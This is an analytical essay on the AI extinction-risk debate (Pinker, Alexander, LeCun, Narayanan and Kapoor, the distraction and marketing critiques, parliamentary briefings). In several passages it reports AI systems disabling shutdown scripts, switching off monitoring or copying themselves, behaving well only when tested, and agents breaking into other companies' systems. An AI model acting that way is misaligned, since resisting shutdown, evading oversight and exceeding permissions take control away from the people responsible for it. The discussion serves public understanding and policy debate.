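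This is a good answer to the claim that comparing an AI's intelligence with a person's is meaningless, but it is weaker evidence that AI will overtake people in every ability the argument depends on. Models in such studies differ enormously in size and training, so it isn't surprising that the big ones do better at nearly everything. The tests also mostly cover skills that a computer can score, not skills such as running a laboratory or holding an alliance together.

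Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually and that AI is much better at some things than others. He sees no reason why progress should level off at or below the human level, and he is right that this level isn't a natural ceiling. But the danger could depend on the abilities that lag. In an older post, Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, he thought motivation and attention were the most likely to need a real breakthrough. Agents now work for hours on one task, which suggests this obstacle was smaller than he thought.

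Pinker also makes the premise harder to defend than necessary by including omniscience. A system doesn't have to know everything, or be good at everything, to break into power stations.

The other half of Pinker's argument, about observation and experiment, is more persuasive, and the evidence for a general factor doesn't address it. The same older post describes AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned Go by playing an enormous number of games against itself, then learned chess well enough within a day to beat the best existing players. It could do this because the rules of chess contain everything there is to know about the game, and a practice game takes almost no time or resources. A system trying to learn how a new virus spreads between people couldn't learn this way. Laboratory experiments take days or months and need equipment and supplies, and somebody may notice them.

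Software is more like chess in this respect, because an agent can try thousands of ways into a network overnight. Pinker's limit therefore protects people considerably against plans that need new biology or new machinery, but very little against hacking. That protection weakens if companies connect AI to automated laboratories. The limit mostly gives people more time and more chances to catch a system doing something it shouldn't.

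### Whether a machine needs a drive to dominate

Pinker also wrote in his letter that the extinction scenarios rest on a confusion between intelligence and a desire for dominance, IT之家 reports. Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador had made this argument most fully in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in *Scientific American*. Social animals compete for rank because ancestors who did so left more offspring. Intelligence may help them compete, but it doesn't make them want to, just as horns don't make a stag want to fight. Zador and LeCun argued that because AI systems have no such ancestors, they won't have a survival instinct or a desire to rule unless somebody builds one in.

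Russell replied in a long exchange with them on Facebook that autumn. His argument was essentially Omohundro's, with a coffee-fetching robot in place of the chess-playing one. The robot is rewarded only for fetching the coffee, and a person might switch it off before it does. It can prevent this by pressing a button, so its best plan always includes pressing the button.

Some numbers make this easy to check. Let the coffee be worth 1 point, and suppose there is a 10% chance that the person switches the robot off before it arrives. If the robot leaves the person alone, it can expect 0.9 points. If it presses the button, it gets 1. Now subtract a penalty of *c* points for pressing the button. The robot leaves the button alone if

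1 − *c* < 0.9,

that is, if the penalty is more than 0.1.

LeCun's answer was essentially to add the penalty. He thought that people clever enough to build such a machine wouldn't be stupid enough to give it an objective with no safeguards, and that if they did, they could correct the objective or build another AI to restrain the first. This works in the example, but a robot in a real kitchen could also lock the door or get the coffee while the person is asleep, and the penalty has to cover those actions too. The developers of a language model can only instil such a penalty through training.

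Researchers have since tried something close to Russell's example on real systems. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave language models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that a script was about to shut down their computer. Several models sometimes edited or disabled the script so that they could finish, in some cases even when instructed not to interfere with it. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the test on a Gemini model and found that the behaviour disappeared once they stated clearly in the instructions that the shutdown took priority over the problems.

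These results support Russell's point. Models with no evolutionary history interfered with a shutdown because it got in the way of a task, or at least because they treated the task as more important. The results also partly support LeCun, because a clear instruction fixed the problem in one model. Nobody knows whether that would hold for a system with much longer plans and more to lose by stopping.

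Pinker was still attacking the biological version in 2022, when he debated the computer scientist Scott Aaronson about whether larger models would keep improving. Readers who discussed *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* quoted Pinker's dismissal of machines with an "alpha-male lust for domination" and complained, rightly, that he hadn't addressed instrumental convergence. Even if Zador and LeCun are right about evolution and machines won't crave power, there is still the danger that a machine will seek power in order to finish its work.

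The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* makes a related objection to Yudkowsky and Soares. They tell the reader that whether Stockfish, a very strong chess program, "wants" to win is "between you and your dictionary." The Hinternet replies that whether a machine really wants anything affects what it will do, and that much of their argument makes sense only if it does.

We can predict Stockfish's moves without settling this question, but the example supports premise 2 less than Yudkowsky and Soares would like. Stockfish plays relentlessly to win but never resists being switched off, because its plans contain only chess moves. Knowing whether an AI system's plans take its own shutdown into account helps most in predicting whether it will resist correction.

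### AI as a normal technology

Premise 3 is about power, which isn't the same as intelligence. Heads of state are rarely the cleverest people in their countries. *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence* presents an email exchange between Hanania and Pinker that grew out of Hanania's argument that intelligence has diminishing returns. If he is right, a system twice as clever as its opponents might be only slightly better at beating them.

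Narayanan and Kapoor developed the most complete account of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which changed the world. With such technologies, researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using them, and organisations rearrange their work around them. The last stage can take decades. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little until they redesigned their factories so that each machine had its own motor, which required new buildings and new ways of training workers.

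Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will become powerful only as fast as people give it responsibility, and that people will do this most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. In their view, a system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail at small jobs long before anyone gave it an important one. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of supervising AI, with the help of audits, monitoring, strict limits on permissions and automatic cut-offs. They don't think people must solve alignment before they can control a very capable system.

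This is a strong reply to the stories about Midas and the paperclips, in which someone gives enormous power to an untested system. It is less convincing when a system behaves well in small jobs because it detects that it is being checked. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that better tests and monitoring can deal with, but models can already sometimes detect a test.

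Slow adoption also protects people only from systems that have left the laboratory. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and no hospital, bank or ministry had to adopt them first. However, OpenAI failed at isolation and monitoring, two safeguards that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The incident therefore makes their advice look sensible, though it also makes their expectation that companies will follow it look optimistic.

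Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, answered the essay in July 2025 with *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which argued, among other things, that people were already using chatbots for serious work without waiting for institutions to approve. The original essay had partly anticipated this by distinguishing how many people use AI from how much they use it. In a 2024 survey, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. That was a fair point about chatbots in 2024, but companies have since given agents whole tasks, so the figure is a poor guide to 2026.

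Narayanan and Kapoor have since defended the thesis mostly by clarifying it. In a guide that September, they wrote that "normal" doesn't mean unimportant or predictable, and that they were offering a whole alternative to the outlook of people who expect superintelligence. In November 2025 they published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk* with several people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI eventually kills everyone. Both sides agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that AI able to do everything people can do would not be a normal technology if somebody deployed it in the next few years.

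Given that last concession, AI systems that spread quickly or escape control are still possible under the thesis, but further off than the AI Futures Project believes. The argument about speed therefore only delays the danger, while the argument about oversight makes it less likely, by an amount that depends on whether companies and governments carry out that oversight.

LeCun relies on a different kind of control. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs his argument from an interview on Lex Fridman's podcast. He expects everyone to have a personal AI assistant that works like a spam filter and is at least as clever as any AI that tries to manipulate them. He also says that countermeasures have always followed new technology, and that breakthroughs in AI spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. This would help a lot against an AI that criminals or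 a single company controlled. But the assistants have to act in their owners' interests, so as a defence against misaligned AI, the plan assumes that developers have aligned most AI.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues the opposite on the same podcast. He compares controlling a superintelligence forever to building a perpetual motion machine, because the most complex software in history would have to run without bugs for a century or more. He may well be right that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, but that doesn't show that the risk is high, since nobody can guarantee that an aircraft won't crash either.

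### Whether AI could kill everyone

Pinker (2026) opens *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, his long reply to Alexander that November, with the ending of *AI 2027*. In that scenario, an AI that has been covering the prairies with factories and solar panels releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030, and drones then hunt down the survivors in bunkers and submarines. Pinker says that Alexander puts the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three, and remarks that the forecast's most likely year, 2027, is only six weeks away. But *AI 2027* gave that year as a guess for when AI would become superhumanly capable, and the passage Pinker quotes places the killing about three years later.

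The story includes drones because killing everyone is difficult. A disaster that killed 99% of the world's eight billion people would leave 80 million alive, and one that killed 99.99% would leave 800,000, many of them in remote places. To kill the survivors deliberately, an AI would need machines that it could build, fuel and repair without human help, and a reason to keep searching for people. Alternatively, it could change the planet so much, for instance by covering the farmland, that people couldn't live on it. Either way, the AI must already control a large part of the world's industry, so extinction requires a much stronger version of premise 3 than a crippling cyberattack does.

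Marcus disputed both the scale and the date of the predicted harm in the title of a September 2026 article, "No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030", addressed to the CNN presenter. He still worries about other dangers from AI. In a 2023 essay, *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he wrote that his near-term worries were mediocre AI, which is unreliable but widely used, and the criminals and terrorists who might use it. He also argued that the damage people can do depends on how much power they have, and that people of ordinary intelligence have done terrible damage throughout history. He signed the pause letter that year.

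Someone who accepts all the risks Marcus describes could still expect AI to cause millions of deaths. His objection greatly lowers the probability of extinction within a few years, and somewhat lowers the probability of extinction later. It barely changes the probability of a disaster on the scale of a war or a pandemic. It also leaves open the possibility that people survive but never regain control, which most people would consider a catastrophe.

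Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, goes further. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, an interview published by Mounk, he says he can't rule out that AI will wipe out humanity, but he ranks it with aliens landing tomorrow and calls it "a made-up risk" that comes mainly from science fiction. Mounk notes that Kaplan has also argued that general AI may already be here. Kaplan can hold both views because he accepts something like premise 1 but rejects what follows from it. The comparison with aliens is weak, though, because companies are spending billions of dollars to develop AI, but not to bring aliens here. Science fiction may explain why the idea is so familiar, but that doesn't make it less likely to be true.

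### Why the two sides still disagree

Koçak and colleagues wanted to know whether people who disagree about AI disagree about facts, predictions or values. They had several language models extract 1,943 conclusions from hundreds of Fridman's interviews and list the premises behind each. The models sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, definitions, claims about causes, and values. On existential risk, 87 conclusions were optimistic and 106 were pessimistic. The researchers paired each optimistic argument with every pessimistic one from a different speaker and had the models look for claims that couldn't both be true.

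Of the 9,182 pairs on existential risk, 82% had contradictory conclusions. The figure was 37% for jobs and 26% for AI's effect on human relationships. Speakers on existential risk mostly disagreed about forecasts and causes, and rarely about current facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both think that human extinction would be unacceptable and describe today's technology in much the same way, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

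More data could in principle settle how fast AI improves, but it won't settle the debate about AI companions. In that debate, one guest cites measurements showing that a chatbot made people less lonely, and another accepts the measurements but doubts that an artificial partner is the kind of thing that should count.

The percentages are less reliable than they would be with 9,182 independent pairs, because the pairs all come from the same 193 conclusions and a guest who made many arguments counts many times. About three quarters of all the conclusions also rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated and the language models filled in. An argument someone gives on a podcast may also not be the reason they hold the view. The study is good evidence of what people say to each other, and it suggests that a sceptic and a worried person who start arguing about today's models are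 probably arguing about the wrong thing.

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, for the study *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). The worried participants were all experts on the subject, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters. They read and discussed each other's arguments and looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would do most to change their minds.

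At the end, the median worried participant gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other. One of the best cruxes they found was whether an organisation such as METR would conclude before 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers estimated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

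Two groups can both think carefully and still reach very different estimates, because small disagreements about each step compound in an argument with several steps. Someone who gives each of the four premises a 67% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets a total of about 20%. Someone who gives each of them just under 19% gets 0.12%. The second person is much more doubtful about every step but doesn't consider any of them absurd, and evidence that settled one premise would still leave the two far apart. The participants may not have reasoned this way, but it would explain why no single crux helped much.

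The two groups were closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and counted a major fall in population or very low well-being as well as extinction. The worried group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Nobody can forecast a thousand years ahead, but most of these sceptics apparently didn't believe that AI is harmless. They expected serious harm to take longer or to take a form other than extinction, which is a reason to prepare differently and perhaps more slowly, but not to do nothing.

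The letters between Pinker and Alexander don't seem to have brought them together either. In the satirical scorecard *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) reports that Pinker dismissed Alexander's odds as "moods with decimal points". She also notes that the two agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. According to IT之家, Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and wants independent oversight and human control. Alexander would add an international agreement to slow AI down, which would require giving up far more than oversight does and is much harder to justify at Pinker's odds. So far Pinker has changed his mind about what language models can do and how reckless companies would be in releasing them, in both cases because of what the models and the companies did.

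## Judging the objections that warnings distract or serve the industry

Pinker and Alexander disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Other critics object to the warnings themselves. Some think talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does, and others think it helps AI companies sell their products or shape the law.

### What the distraction hypothesis claims

The simplest form of the distraction hypothesis predicts that, because attention is limited, people who hear about extinction will become less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes, told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

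In Noema, Blake Richards and his co-authors argued that talk of extinction could distract the public, officials and researchers from mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse of AI. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender wrote in Scientific American that companies' research reports misdirect regulators towards "imaginary scenarios". The House of Lords took a milder view. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, but didn't rule out catastrophe.

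Warnings about extinction could distract governments without distracting the public. A ministry with ten officials may not have time to draft two laws, but a reader can easily worry about two things at once. Even if attention is limited, the warnings distract only if they draw it away from other AI problems. Someone reading about extinction might otherwise have spent the time on football, or might go on to read about deepfakes.

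### Three experiments with 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the simplest form of the distraction hypothesis in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited people through Prolific for three preregistered experiments, with 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

The researchers assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The fourth, a control group, read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of *The New York Times*, so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant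 the impact would be if they happened. Not every study used all three questions.

The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. The P values are adjusted for the number of tests because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect (points) | Adjusted P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
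| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. Only one of their seven effects on ratings of immediate harms was negative, the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2. That fall narrowly missed the 5% threshold and shouldn't be dismissed, but the larger Study 3 didn't reproduce it. The 95% intervals for Study 3, calculated from the effects and P values, exclude a fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of the three ten-point scales. The two studies weren't identical, though. In Study 2, half the participants were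 British, and every participant rated one statement per type of risk instead of all of them.

Participants also remained more worried about present harms than about a catastrophe. In Study 3, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which may mean that some weren't picturing human extinction when they rated a catastrophe.

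The experiments are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people care less about bias or job losses, but they don't show what months of such coverage would do. They also compared reading those headlines with reading nothing, whereas an editor who runs a story about extinction may drop one about bias to make room. And people can rate two dangers equally high but give time or money to only one. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, which is a more cautious claim than the paper's title makes.

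### Newsrooms, funders and legislatures

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against the claim that warnings distract individuals, but leaves open whether such distraction affects political agendas, funding and regulators. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

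The share of AI news stories that cover present harms can fall even as the number of those stories rises. Suppose a newspaper runs ten stories about AI in a month, six of them about present harms. After a scare it runs twenty, eight of them about present harms. The share has fallen from 60% to 40%, but the number has risen by a third. A critic of the warnings could report the fall in share, and an advocate could report the rise in number. A fair test would count the stories before and after a burst of warnings, and compare them with coverage of another technology over the same months. No such study of September 2026 seems to exist yet.

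*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed defence of the warnings. It cites a 2023 analysis in which Grunewald found that Google searches about AI ethics held steady or rose while worry about extinction grew, and that AI ethics organisations still got funding. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other present harms, but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses.

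This is strong evidence against the claim that governments have abandoned present harms. It is weaker evidence that the warnings did not reduce action on those harms, because nobody knows how many laws on bias would have passed otherwise. Swoboda and colleagues concede there may be some trade-offs. For example, cleaning bias out of training data might be a priority for one group and useless to the other. Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction, so the examples are worth checking independently.

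The drafting of the EU AI Act is a small example of misdirected attention, though the exaggerated danger was mass manipulation rather than extinction. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) describes how early drafts treated *emotion AI*, software that claims to read people's feelings, as a tool for such manipulation. Rules written for that danger could have missed ordinary uses such as screening job applicants. Campaigners then got lawmakers to concentrate on the harm the software was actually doing. So an exaggerated danger can shape a draft law, but critics can correct the draft before it passes.

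Researchers who criticise technology can be distracted too. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 complaint by Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society. He argues that academics who denounce technology's harms often study the latest fashionable invention, which few people use yet, instead of technologies that are hurting people now. If he is right, novelty draws attention away from present harms even among people who never mention extinction.

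### Criti-hype and regulatory capture

Vinsel also coined the word *criti-hype* in 2021, for criticism that both depends on hype about a technology and adds to it. His targets included critics outside the industry. For example, a company might claim that its software can read minds, and a campaigner might warn that it will therefore end private thought. The campaigner would be criticising the company but also spreading its claim, without first asking whether the software works.

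The word now often refers to companies and their staff. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, uses it for exaggerated self-criticism that promotes a technology's power, and complains that journalists repeat the warnings without asking for evidence. Jones, who wrote this for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, still thinks that rogue AI building bioweapons or attacking infrastructure is a serious risk, but he argues that constant exaggeration makes such risks harder to believe.

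Accusations like these are older than ChatGPT. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) collects several from critics who said Elon Musk was spreading fear to increase sales or get ahead in the race to build AI. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* notes that in 2019 OpenAI called its model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, then released it without any disaster. The article also suggests why frightening customers might work. Research going back to the 1940s has found that admitting a weakness can make an argument more persuasive, especially to a sceptical audience.

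In 2023 Andrew Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and use, as TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI* reports. By October 2026 he was also listing publicity and investors' money as motives, according to NDTV Profit. The investor Steve Eisman similarly says that AI companies have nothing to protect them from rivals and are "trying to manufacture a crisis that will create regulation", according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*.

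Economists call it *regulatory capture* when an industry gets regulation to serve its own interests over the public's. A rule can favor large companies by imposing the same costs on companies of every size. Suppose a safety rule cost every developer $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a rival with $100 million would spend 20%. A rule that made developers liable for anything others did with a downloaded model would hurt open-source developers even more, since they can't see or stop that use. But a rule that applied only to the largest developers would put the burden on the companies Ng accuses. Whether a proposal serves those companies depends on details like these, which anyone can check without knowing why a company supports it.

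Some critics in autumn 2026 objected to the warnings without accusing anyone of bad faith. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning can be both sincere and good advertising, "intentional or not". Companies that want to be worth trillions need investors to believe their technology is enormously powerful, and saying it could end civilisation makes it sound that way. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, believes that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger meant what they posted that September, but thinks such claims may still hide present dangers and work as salesmanship.

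Ball also thinks the language of the warnings moves responsibility away from companies. Reporters described OpenAI's agents as having "gone rogue", and an outside report on the attack called some of them "recruiters" and "coordinators", as if they were staff. He points out that people at OpenAI could have switched the agents off at any time if they had been watching. Someone explaining the risks can avoid this by naming the company in the same sentence as the agents.

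### Comparing the accusation with the record

Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) puts the accusation most bluntly: insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. If insiders issue warnings mainly to sell AI or obtain favorable regulation, several things should follow.

| What the accusation predicts | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
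| --- | --- | --- |
| The people who warn stand to gain | The heads of three leading AI companies signed the 2023 sentence on extinction | So did many academics with no AI company to promote |
| Employees who warn keep their shares | Some who signed the July 2026 letter may own shares | Coxon left before his shares vested |
| Companies don't give up sales or progress | OpenAI withheld GPT-2 and then released it | OpenAI paused training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 |
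| Warnings increase when companies need money | OpenAI and Anthropic were considering share offerings in autumn 2026 | The pause letter came out more than three years earlier |
| Warnings lead to rules that suit the companies | Company heads have asked for regulation | Members of Congress have called for a pause and a ban |

The warnings from the academics and Coxon are hard to explain as marketing, though they may benefit in other ways. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* mentions podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups. It also argues that warnings are terrible marketing, because they could lead to a halt in building data centres and damage the share offerings. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports a response of this kind that November. After Meta's chief AI officer wrote that people could lose control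 of superintelligence, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

The pauses and the shelved model are weaker evidence. OpenAI acted after its agents had broken into other people's systems, so it had legal and commercial reasons to be careful. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to release also attracts attention, as happened with GPT-2. But a company can't sell a model it has withheld, and if it wanted only the attention, it could warn about the model and release it anyway.

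Companies have also tried to keep some concerns quiet. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2024 complaint to the US financial regulator in which whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's contracts stopped employees from reporting safety risks to the authorities. If the allegation is true, it is evidence against a strategy of advertising danger. Swoboda and colleagues add that industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down their products' harms.

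The idea that fear attracts investment has less support than its popularity suggests. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to 2023, to $25.2 billion, while warnings were multiplying, but Swoboda and colleagues think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's appearance made investors more interested and other people more worried. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi give Serazio a little support, because their headlines made readers see AI as more capable of catastrophe. But the experiments don't show that readers also thought AI was better at office work, or wanted to buy it. A researcher could test this by showing investors or business customers a warning and asking what they would pay for the product.

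The accusation can also become impossible to test. Ng thinks companies stoke fear to attract money, while Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes a rival theory that they call for a slower pace to spend less. Either could be true of some companies. But if critics treat both faster and slower spending as proof of a selfish motive, no behaviour could count against the accusation.

The record best fits mixed motives. It doesn't support the claim that the warnings as a whole are a marketing campaign, but it is consistent with companies using a concern they didn't invent. Showing that someone is sincere also doesn't answer Serazio or Ball, whose objections are about the warnings' effects.

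### How much a self-interested warning is worth

A claim can be true even if the person making it profits from it. A roofer who says your roof leaks wants the work, but the roof may still leak, and you can check by looking in the attic. The roofer's motive matters most when you can't check. How much it matters depends on whether the roofer would have said the same about a sound roof.

The same reasoning works for a company that warns that its newest model often breaks the rules of its tests. By Bayes' theorem,

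odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the claim is true ÷ chance of the warning if it is false).

Suppose a listener initially gives the claim a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. They think the company would issue this warning 90% of the time if the claim were true, and 60% of the time if it were false, because the publicity is useful. The warning therefore multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises the probability to only about 14%. Now suppose the warning comes from an independent tester with nothing to gain, who would issue it 60% of the time if the claim were true and 10% of the time if it were false. This warning multiplies the odds by 6, which raises the probability to 40%.

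If the company would issue the warning equally often whether or not the danger is real, the listener should stay at 10%. The company's motive then makes the warning worthless as evidence without making the claim less likely. Critics are therefore wrong to conclude that AI must be safe because a company profits from calling it dangerous.

Reassurances deserve the same skepticism as warnings, because some of the people offering them could lose from strict rules. Ng founded a company that teaches people to use AI, and the person TechNewsWorld quotes calling the warnings "all PR" co-founded an open-source AI foundation.

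A speaker can be honest and still be guessing, so a journalist should ask how they know as well as what they have to gain. Ball complains that nobody asked Hubinger how he got his figure.

### Whether warnings speed up development

Some people who take the danger seriously fear that warning about it makes it worse. If someone says that AI could become powerful enough to overthrow governments, an ambitious listener may decide to build it first.

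Yudkowsky is the best-known example. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate general AI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in it, helped DeepMind get funding when few investors took the idea seriously, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was probably teasing an opponent when he added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. But DeepMind's founders did meet Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through a conference Yudkowsky had helped start.

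Fear of the technology also influenced OpenAI's beginnings. In a 2015 email to Musk that later came out in their legal dispute, Altman wrote that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. Someone who accepts the warning but thinks a halt is impossible can logically reach this conclusion, and each new laboratory founded for this reason adds a competitor for the others to worry about.

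This shows that warnings can inspire people to build AI, but not how much sooner AI arrived because of them. Faster chips and the commercial success of ChatGPT would have attracted money anyway. The effect was probably largest when few people had thought about general AI, because a warning could then introduce a wealthy listener to the idea. By 2026, investors already knew that AI might be powerful, so hearing it from Coxon probably made little difference.

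Governments may be more susceptible to talk of doomsday now. Swoboda and colleagues report that the *Nature* editorial also blamed such talk for encouraging nations to race each other. They reply that warnings don't have to present AI as an all-powerful prize, since some are about ordinary language models that could help a terrorist make a biological weapon.

Explainers have some control over whether their warnings encourage a race. "Whoever builds superintelligence will rule the world" gives a government a reason to hurry. If the message is instead "Whoever builds superintelligence may lose control of it," the government has a reason for caution, because winning the race wouldn't protect it. Researchers could compare the two messages by asking officials who have heard one or the other whether they would rather fund a national project or negotiate a treaty.

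## Briefing legislators and judging whether it is too early to legislate

Most legislators have to form a view of AI without the time or staff to study it. A British MP has three to five staff, who mostly deal with constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none. What legislators know about alignment concerns therefore depends a lot on who asks to meet them. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, García Martínez and her colleagues at ControlAI briefed more than 70 UK parliamentarians, and she later published an account of their approach.

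### Inside a 45-minute briefing

Just over a third of the parliamentarians were MPs, about as many sat in the Lords, and the rest came from the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for small tasks like drafting a speech. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones!"

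She first looked for parliamentarians who were already interested in AI, but this was slow, so she started writing to people she had no connection with. More of them agreed to meet than she expected. If they didn't answer, she kept writing. She says nobody got angry and some thanked her for persisting. At the end of a meeting, she tried to ask which colleagues might also be interested.

The briefer opens the meeting by handing over the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement from 2023, with its list of signatories. If she began by saying that AI could cause extinction, the listener would ask "How so?", and she would have to defend a startling claim before explaining anything. Parliamentarians look through the list for names they recognise, and some are disturbed to find the heads of the companies building the technology. She then asks what is worrying these people, which leads into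 the explanation. But a legislator who later hears from Andrew Ng or Yann LeCun may feel misled, and she could prevent this by mentioning that some prominent experts disagree.

To explain the mechanism, García Martínez says that AI is "grown, not built" and that companies are now making agents as well as tools. Her main evidence is a December 2024 study by Apollo Research. The researchers gave models a goal, often told them to pursue it at all costs, and let them discover that their developers planned to interfere. In a small share of runs, some models then tried to switch off monitoring software or copy themselves. García Martínez also brings press articles, which parliamentarians often ask to keep. She recommends one from *The Times* headlined "'Scheming' ChatGPT tried to stop itself from being shut down". The headline leaves out the instruction and how rarely this happened, so a briefer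 who gives parliamentarians the article should explain both.

She also compares AI with other dangerous industries. Engineers have to show that a bridge can carry several times its expected load, and drug companies have to complete trials, so she asks why AI companies should be exempt. Anyone who rejects the comparison has to argue either that those standards are too strict or that AI is too different for them to apply. The second argument is stronger, because engineers know what load a bridge must carry, but no test can yet show that an AI system will behave well in untested situations. A law requiring proof of safety might therefore act as a ban, and legislators should know that before supporting it.

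The briefer then asks the politician to support ControlAI's statement in public. García Martínez pays more attention to the answer than to compliments, because politicians rarely tell a visitor that the meeting wasted their time.

Some parliamentarians reply that the warnings from the heads of AI companies are only advertising. She points to the scientists and employees who have given the same warnings. Others despair of regulation because governments haven't even managed to get videos of suicides off the internet. She says this is why governments should act before a technology is released, since nobody can uninvent it afterwards. That is a good argument for acting early, but a government that failed at the easier job of removing videos may also fail at regulating AI, however early it starts. To answer that doubt, a briefer needs to propose a measure the government could enforce.

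García Martínez advises people who believe AI could cause extinction not to hide that belief. Her colleagues had been wrongly told that no lawmaker would sign a statement in such strong language.

### One in three, or nearly one in two

When García Martínez wrote her account, about one in three of the lawmakers she and her colleagues had met had backed the campaign. A year later, lgonza and a co-author gave a figure of about 48.5% on the Effective Altruism Forum. The two figures have different denominators. García Martínez counted every lawmaker the team had met by May 2025. The later figure covers a longer period and counts only politicians who didn't already support the campaign when they met with it, which leaves out anyone who signed without a meeting.

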